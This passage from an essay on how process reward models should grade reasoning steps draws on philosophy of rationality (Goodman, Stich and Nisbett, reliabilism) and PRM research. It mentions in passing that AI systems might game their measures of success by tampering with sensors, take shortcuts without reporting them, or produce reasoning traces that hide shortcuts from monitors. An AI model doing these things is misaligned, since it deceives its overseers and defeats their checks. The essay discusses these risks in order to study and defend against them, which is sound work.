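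The graders would also have to be equally strict. The PRM trained on Qwen's rollout labels rejected most error-free solutions to olympiad problems, and a generator trained under such a grader might become cautious simply because it failed so often. Researchers could adjust the pass thresholds until both PRMs passed the same share of steps, so that they differed only in which steps they passed.

On ordinary mathematics the generators might end up similar, since graders with different standards agree about most steps. The experiment should therefore include many problems on which the standards conflict, such as problems where a solver can easily recover from a false statement. Uesato and colleagues expect larger differences outside mathematics, where bad reasoning is less likely to spoil the result and manipulation may even improve it. Medical cases would be a good test, because a model can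 name the right drug without checking for allergies.

To measure character, the researchers would sample each generator's answers without reranking. They could ask for a stated probability with each answer and compute the Brier score, and include unanswerable questions to see how often the model guesses. They could also leave shortcuts open in some tasks and compare how often the model takes them with how often it mentions them. Some of the problems should come from fields absent from training, because a habit confined to the training problems would be weak evidence of the model's character. The researchers would need several training runs of each version before attributing a difference to the grading standard, since two runs under the same grader can turn out differently.

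## On what grounds can one standard be preferred to another?

Suppose researchers ran that experiment and found that grading for correctness made a model cautious, while grading for utility made it bold. They would still need a reason to prefer one habit to the other. Philosophers looking for such a reason have appealed to considered human judgement, to truth and to the reasoner's own goals.

Formal logic alone can't justify preferring one standard of reasoning to another. *Reason and Rationality*, a survey of this debate, points out that the laws of logic don't imply anything about what people ought to believe, so someone has to add a rule for applying them. One law of logic is that "Q" follows from "P" and "if P then Q". One rule based on this law is never to deny what follows from earlier steps. Another is to write only what follows from them. A solver who writes "suppose $n$ is 12" obeys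 the first rule and breaks the second, so two graders could cite the same law and give the step opposite grades.

### Fit with considered judgement

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that a rule of inference is justified if it fits the inferences people accept, and that an inference is justified if it fits the rules they accept. When a rule and an inference conflict, people give up whichever they are less attached to. Goodman wrote that "in the agreement achieved lies the only justification needed for either". John Rawls later named this agreement reflective equilibrium.

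People who write grading instructions work in much the same way. Suppose a team fails any step that takes more than 30 seconds to confirm, then finds a sound olympiad proof whose steps take ten minutes each. The team can keep the rule and fail the proof, or relax the rule and pass the proof. For Goodman, the justified choice is whichever combination of rule and verdict the team still accepts after reflection.

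L. J. Cohen used this idea in *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981) to defend ordinary people's reasoning against psychologists who had reported systematic errors in it. He argued that if the norms of reasoning come from people's considered judgements, people's underlying ability to reason can't be at fault, and their mistakes must be slips. In *Is Man a Rational Animal?*, Stich illustrates the difference between ability and performance with the sentence "What what what he wanted cost would buy in Germany was amazing." English grammar may well allow it, but most readers reject it because short-term memory can't cope with its structure.

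A long, valid step can be like that sentence. Labellers may accept every rule it uses and still reject it because they can't keep track of all its parts. So a verdict reached in 30 seconds is weak evidence of considered judgement, and even Goodman and Cohen would have reason to distrust it.

### Bad rules that people accept

The philosopher Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett replied that people can accept a bad rule after reflection. *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (Stich and Nisbett, 1980) quotes an 1874 logic textbook by Henry Coppée, who had presumably reflected on the rule he was teaching. The textbook commits the gambler's fallacy by claiming that a face of a die becomes more likely to appear the longer it has failed to.

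Another of their examples resembles a step a grader might see. In it, 581 of 664 treated patients recovered, as did 287 of 328 untreated patients. Both rates are 87.5%, so the data give no reason to think the treatment works. Yet many people shown data like these conclude that it does, and defend this by pointing out that most treated patients recovered. A labeller who reasons this way would pass the step "most treated patients recovered, so the treatment works", and might still pass it after thinking it over.

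Defenders of Goodman can answer that people give up such rules once someone explains the mistake. Stich and Nisbett agree that this often happens, but they also led a few people who had correctly rejected the gambler's fallacy to doubt themselves, by arguing that a run of heads must be followed by extra tails if the numbers are to even out. So the rules people accept on reflection may depend on who guides them. This part of Stich and Nisbett's case is weaker than the rest, because they stopped before convincing anyone of the fallacy and admit that there is less evidence about which rules people accept this way than about the errors people make.

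An obvious repair is to count only the judgement of experts, roughly as OpenAI did when it screened labellers for agreement with its researchers. Stich and Nisbett rejected this repair because if "justified" meant "accepted by the experts", anyone who said the experts were wrong about a rule would be contradicting themselves, which they plainly are not. Stich and Nisbett proposed instead that calling a rule justified means saying that it fits the considered practice of whichever people the speaker thinks appropriate. Some disputes about whose practice counts would then have no rational solution, and they compared these to political disputes, which power and historical accident help to settle.

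On this view, calling a step in PRM800K "good" means that it fits the practice of the people OpenAI thought appropriate. This describes the dataset fairly, but it gives outsiders no reason to adopt that standard. Stich (1988) also abandoned the proposal in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, partly because a community could choose a charismatic crank as its expert.

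### Do cultures disagree about good reasoning?

Whose judgement counts would matter more if cultures disagreed about good reasoning. Stich cites a 1986 study of the Yoruba of West Africa by Barry Hallen and J. O. Sodipo. They reported that the word *mo*, which dictionaries translate as "knowledge", covers only what a person has witnessed. Most scientific knowledge would fall under *gbagbo*, usually translated as "belief", and so would nearly every factual step in a language model's trace, since the model learned its facts from text. Stich warns that evidence of this kind is scarce and hard to interpret.

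Later experiments seemed to find large differences. In 2001, Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stich told students about Bob, who believes that his friend Jill drives an American car because she has long driven a Buick. Bob doesn't know that the Buick has been stolen and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. About a quarter of the Western students said that Bob really knew she drove an American car, compared with more than half of the East Asian students, though there were only 23 of them. In 2015, Hamid Seyedsayamdost and, separately, Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan repeated the test and found no such difference. Edouard Machery and colleagues then tested similar stories in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States, and people in all four countries tended to say that the character didn't know.

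Research on contradictions followed a similar course. In 1999, Kaiping Peng and Nisbett reported that American students who read two conflicting claims tended to side more strongly with one, while Chinese students gave both some credit. Hugo Mercier and colleagues tested for this difference in 2015 and found that Eastern and Western participants behaved much alike.

These results cover only a few tasks, but they weaken the case that cultures have deeply different standards of reasoning. In step grading, disagreements among people doing the same job, such as REVEAL's annotators, are better documented than disagreements between cultures. Even if every culture agreed on a standard, it could still be wrong, because people everywhere can accept the same fallacy.

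### Rewarding steps that people can check

AI researchers who want to reward human-endorsed steps usually defend this on practical grounds, not Goodman's. *The spectrum* (2022), an influential case written by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun for the research organisation Ought, argues for building AI systems from parts whose roles people understand, and for judging each part by whether it does its job well.

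One argument for grading steps rather than outcomes is that many important tasks have no outcome available to learn from. Waiting thirty years to grade a policy forecast is impractical, but people can check now whether the forecaster consulted the right studies and weighed them sensibly. The other argument is that a measure of success can't perfectly distinguish things that are good from things that look good, so a capable system might raise its score by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. Uesato and colleagues add that developers can penalise tampering they notice, but some may be undetectable.

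*Thoughts on process-based supervision* notes that the idea is now also called MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". The overseer considers an action's likely long-term effects before approving it, but the model gets no reward for what actually happens later, so it gains nothing from a step whose only purpose is to set up a cheat.

Ought concedes that "you could almost always do better through end-to-end training" on any single measure. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole came to outperform those built from separate, understandable parts. Developers who insist on understandable steps may therefore have to accept worse results.

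The most serious objection is that people will reject correct reasoning they can't follow, and this happens more often as models improve. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* reports, for example, that apparently no human had yet understood OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, although it had a Lean certificate. A model trained to satisfy human checkers might learn to explain such a proof in smaller steps, which would be useful, but it might also learn to avoid the ideas behind the proof. Uesato and colleagues accept that step grading can compete in general only if human understanding improves, perhaps with help from AI. One way AI could help is through debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.

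Much of the harm comes from giving unconfirmed steps the same label as false ones. A separate "could not confirm" label would avoid teaching the model that those steps were wrong, and developers could still refuse to rely on them where mistakes are dangerous.

The practical defence survives Stich and Nisbett's criticism better than Goodman's theory does. In that defence, human approval is a means of keeping AI systems under control, so people don't have to be the final authority on good reasoning. They still have to be competent, because a labeller who commits the gambler's fallacy is a bad grader.

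### Rewarding whatever leads to the truth

In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Goldman treated inference separately, because even good reasoning can start from false premises. He required an inference to be conditionally reliable, meaning roughly that it usually leads from true beliefs to true beliefs. Reliabilism easily explains what is wrong with the gambler's fallacy, because the fallacy produces false predictions however many people endorse it.

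The closest position in AI is to reward whatever leads to right answers. Uesato and colleagues recommend this where a reliable and complete measure of success exists. It also requires less human-supplied text. In their experiments, a final answer took one to four tokens per question, while a worked solution took hundreds. With majority voting, generators trained on the two kinds of data had nearly the same rate of wrong answers (23.5% and 22.3%).

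Reliabilism and answer-based rewards still treat lucky guesses differently. A reliabilist gives a lucky guess no credit because guessing usually fails, while an answer-based reward gives it full credit. Over many problems the difference shrinks, because a model that keeps guessing is wrong more often than right.

A harder problem for reliabilism, known as the generality problem, is that every step belongs to many kinds of process, each with its own success rate. For example, the solver declared 481 prime after finding that it has no prime factor up to 11. For whole numbers from 12 to 168, this method is always right, because the smallest exception is 169, or 13 × 13. From 169 to 500, it is right for 56 of the 69 numbers that pass the check, or 81%. For 481, it is always wrong. To grade the step by its reliability, someone has to choose the range, and reliabilism alone doesn't settle the choice.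 A PRM trained on answer-based labels will group similar steps in some way, but nobody chose the grouping and it may be hard to discover.

Reliabilism also seems to give too little weight to reasons. The philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence of his power. Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks the belief is unjustified, although a reliable process produced it. A model that writes an irrelevant argument and then the right answer is in a similar position. Someone who knows the model's track record may reasonably trust the answer, but anyone else needs an argument they can assess.

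Developers also need independent evidence that a process is reliable. In an example by Jonathan Vogel, a driver called Roxanne believes her fuel gauge whenever it reads "full", concludes each time that it was right, and eventually decides that it is accurate. A developer who tests a PRM only on more labels from the same completer makes a similar mistake. A good result would show only that the PRM predicts those labels, which may not identify good reasoning.

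### Goals and the rules of a field

Stich prefers to judge ways of thinking by how well they lead to things people value, such as true beliefs, happiness or the power to predict and control nature. The survey *Reason and Rationality* uses "pragmatism" for a version of this view in which a reasoning process is good if it efficiently achieves the reasoner's goals. It argues that theories based on goals can explain why good reasoning matters, whereas it is hard to see why anyone should follow rules of reasoning for their own sake.

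The right standard for a step grader depends on the task. A mathematics tutor should write steps a student can follow, while a researcher looking for a proof may prefer a bold guess that suggests a new approach. The two could grade the same step differently without either being mistaken.

But somebody has to decide whose goals count. A patient who wants reassurance might prefer reasoning that plays down a worrying test result, and a company might prefer reasoning that sells its products. Stich accepts that people who value different ways of thinking for their own sake may have few arguments left to offer each other. That is a serious problem for a grader whose developer chose goals that its users never saw.

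Letting each field set its own rules is one way to limit the developer's influence. Stich and Nisbett say that deferring to experts is generally right, and that someone who insists a theorem is valid when leading mathematicians disagree is a fool. Specialists also know which warrants, in Toulmin's sense, have good backing and which omissions are dangerous. The medical PRM in *MedPRMBench* found far more faulty steps than the mathematical PRMs did.

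Having conventions doesn't make a field reliable, since astrologers have them too. Even a good field can be slow to change its conventions, as doctors were with their aspirin guidelines after the trials of 2018. A field's rules therefore need an outside check, such as whether patients do better when doctors follow them, and that check depends on goals or on truth.

### Grading no steps

Developers could also avoid choosing a standard by leaving the steps ungraded. The best argument for this policy comes from Google's accidental penalty, after which the model's written reasoning was less reliable for detecting its shortcuts. A trace that developers don't penalise can remain useful evidence of what a model is doing.

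A developer who rewards only final answers still influences the steps. Uesato and colleagues make this point about a solution that contained the phrase "2 days in a day" but reached the right number of face masks. Because training had rewarded only the answer, the steps didn't have to make sense to a reader or even be correct in ordinary English. Such training favours whatever text tends to come before right answers, so it could also make the steps less useful as evidence.

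A compromise is to grade steps but keep the scores out of training. People could use the scores to find suspicious traces or to choose among finished solutions. The separation would have to be strict, because a developer who repeatedly adjusted training until the scores improved would bring back some of the same pressure.

### Making the standard explicit

The simplest practical proposal is to publish the grader's instructions. OpenAI, DeepMind and AWS have done so, which is how outsiders know about OpenAI's 30-second rule. But instructions don't show how people or models apply them, as Xiong and colleagues found when they changed their judge's training labels but not its prompt. So developers should also publish the labelling rule, a sample of graded traces and the method for combining scores. For rollout labels, they should name the completer and the problems.

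Scoring each criterion separately would show a developer when a step is true but useless, or false but likely to lead to the right answer. REVEAL's annotators judged facts and inferences separately, and DuaShepherd predicts one score for a step's correctness and another for its chance of leading to the right answer.

An average score can obscure opposite results under different standards of rationality. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whole models in six domains, including game theory and collective rationality. One test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. When the game is played once, the benchmark counts betrayal as rational, following standard game theory. When the game repeats indefinitely, the benchmark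 rewards the efficient outcome, which cooperation produces. A model that always cooperates would do badly on the single game and well on the repeated one, and its average would be mediocre.

Scoring each criterion separately only postpones the choice between standards if the developer needs a single number for best-of-N or reinforcement learning. FaithMed gives its medical criteria little weight relative to the final answer, while LegalReasoner uses the lowest score as the overall score. These formulas reveal more about the developer's priorities than the list of criteria does.

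Keeping graders' disagreements in the data is less common. Uesato and colleagues reported how often one or both raters found an error, and the REVEAL dataset includes its contested answers as a separate set. In a related 2020 project, Yixin Nie, Xiang Zhou and Mohit Bansal collected 100 judgements on each of 4,645 examples, most of which asked whether one sentence followed from another. Models did almost perfectly where people agreed but barely better than guessing where people disagreed most, a weakness that a benchmark hides if it drops contested examples.

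A PRM could learn to predict the share of graders who would pass a step, but that share alone wouldn't show why graders disagree. If three of five graders pass a step, the other two may have found a mistake or may want more explanation. A developer who recorded their reasons would know whether to correct the step or let the user choose how much detail to see.

The last proposal is to name the intended standard for each task. FaithMed does this by basing its rewards on the five stages of evidence-based medicine, and Gonzalez and colleagues did so by giving AI judges two rubrics for proofs. In their test, GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts was almost the same under both rubrics, so naming a standard doesn't guarantee that the grader will apply it.

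Developers can check whether a grader applies its stated standard by testing it on steps where the standards disagree. A grader of deductive validity should pass the argument that toasters are time-travel devices because they are made of gold, while a grader of factual accuracy should fail it. A grader of correctness should fail the false factorisation of 200,000 even if the completer often recovers from it. If a grader gives the wrong verdict on many such steps, the developer should change either the grader or the name of the standard.
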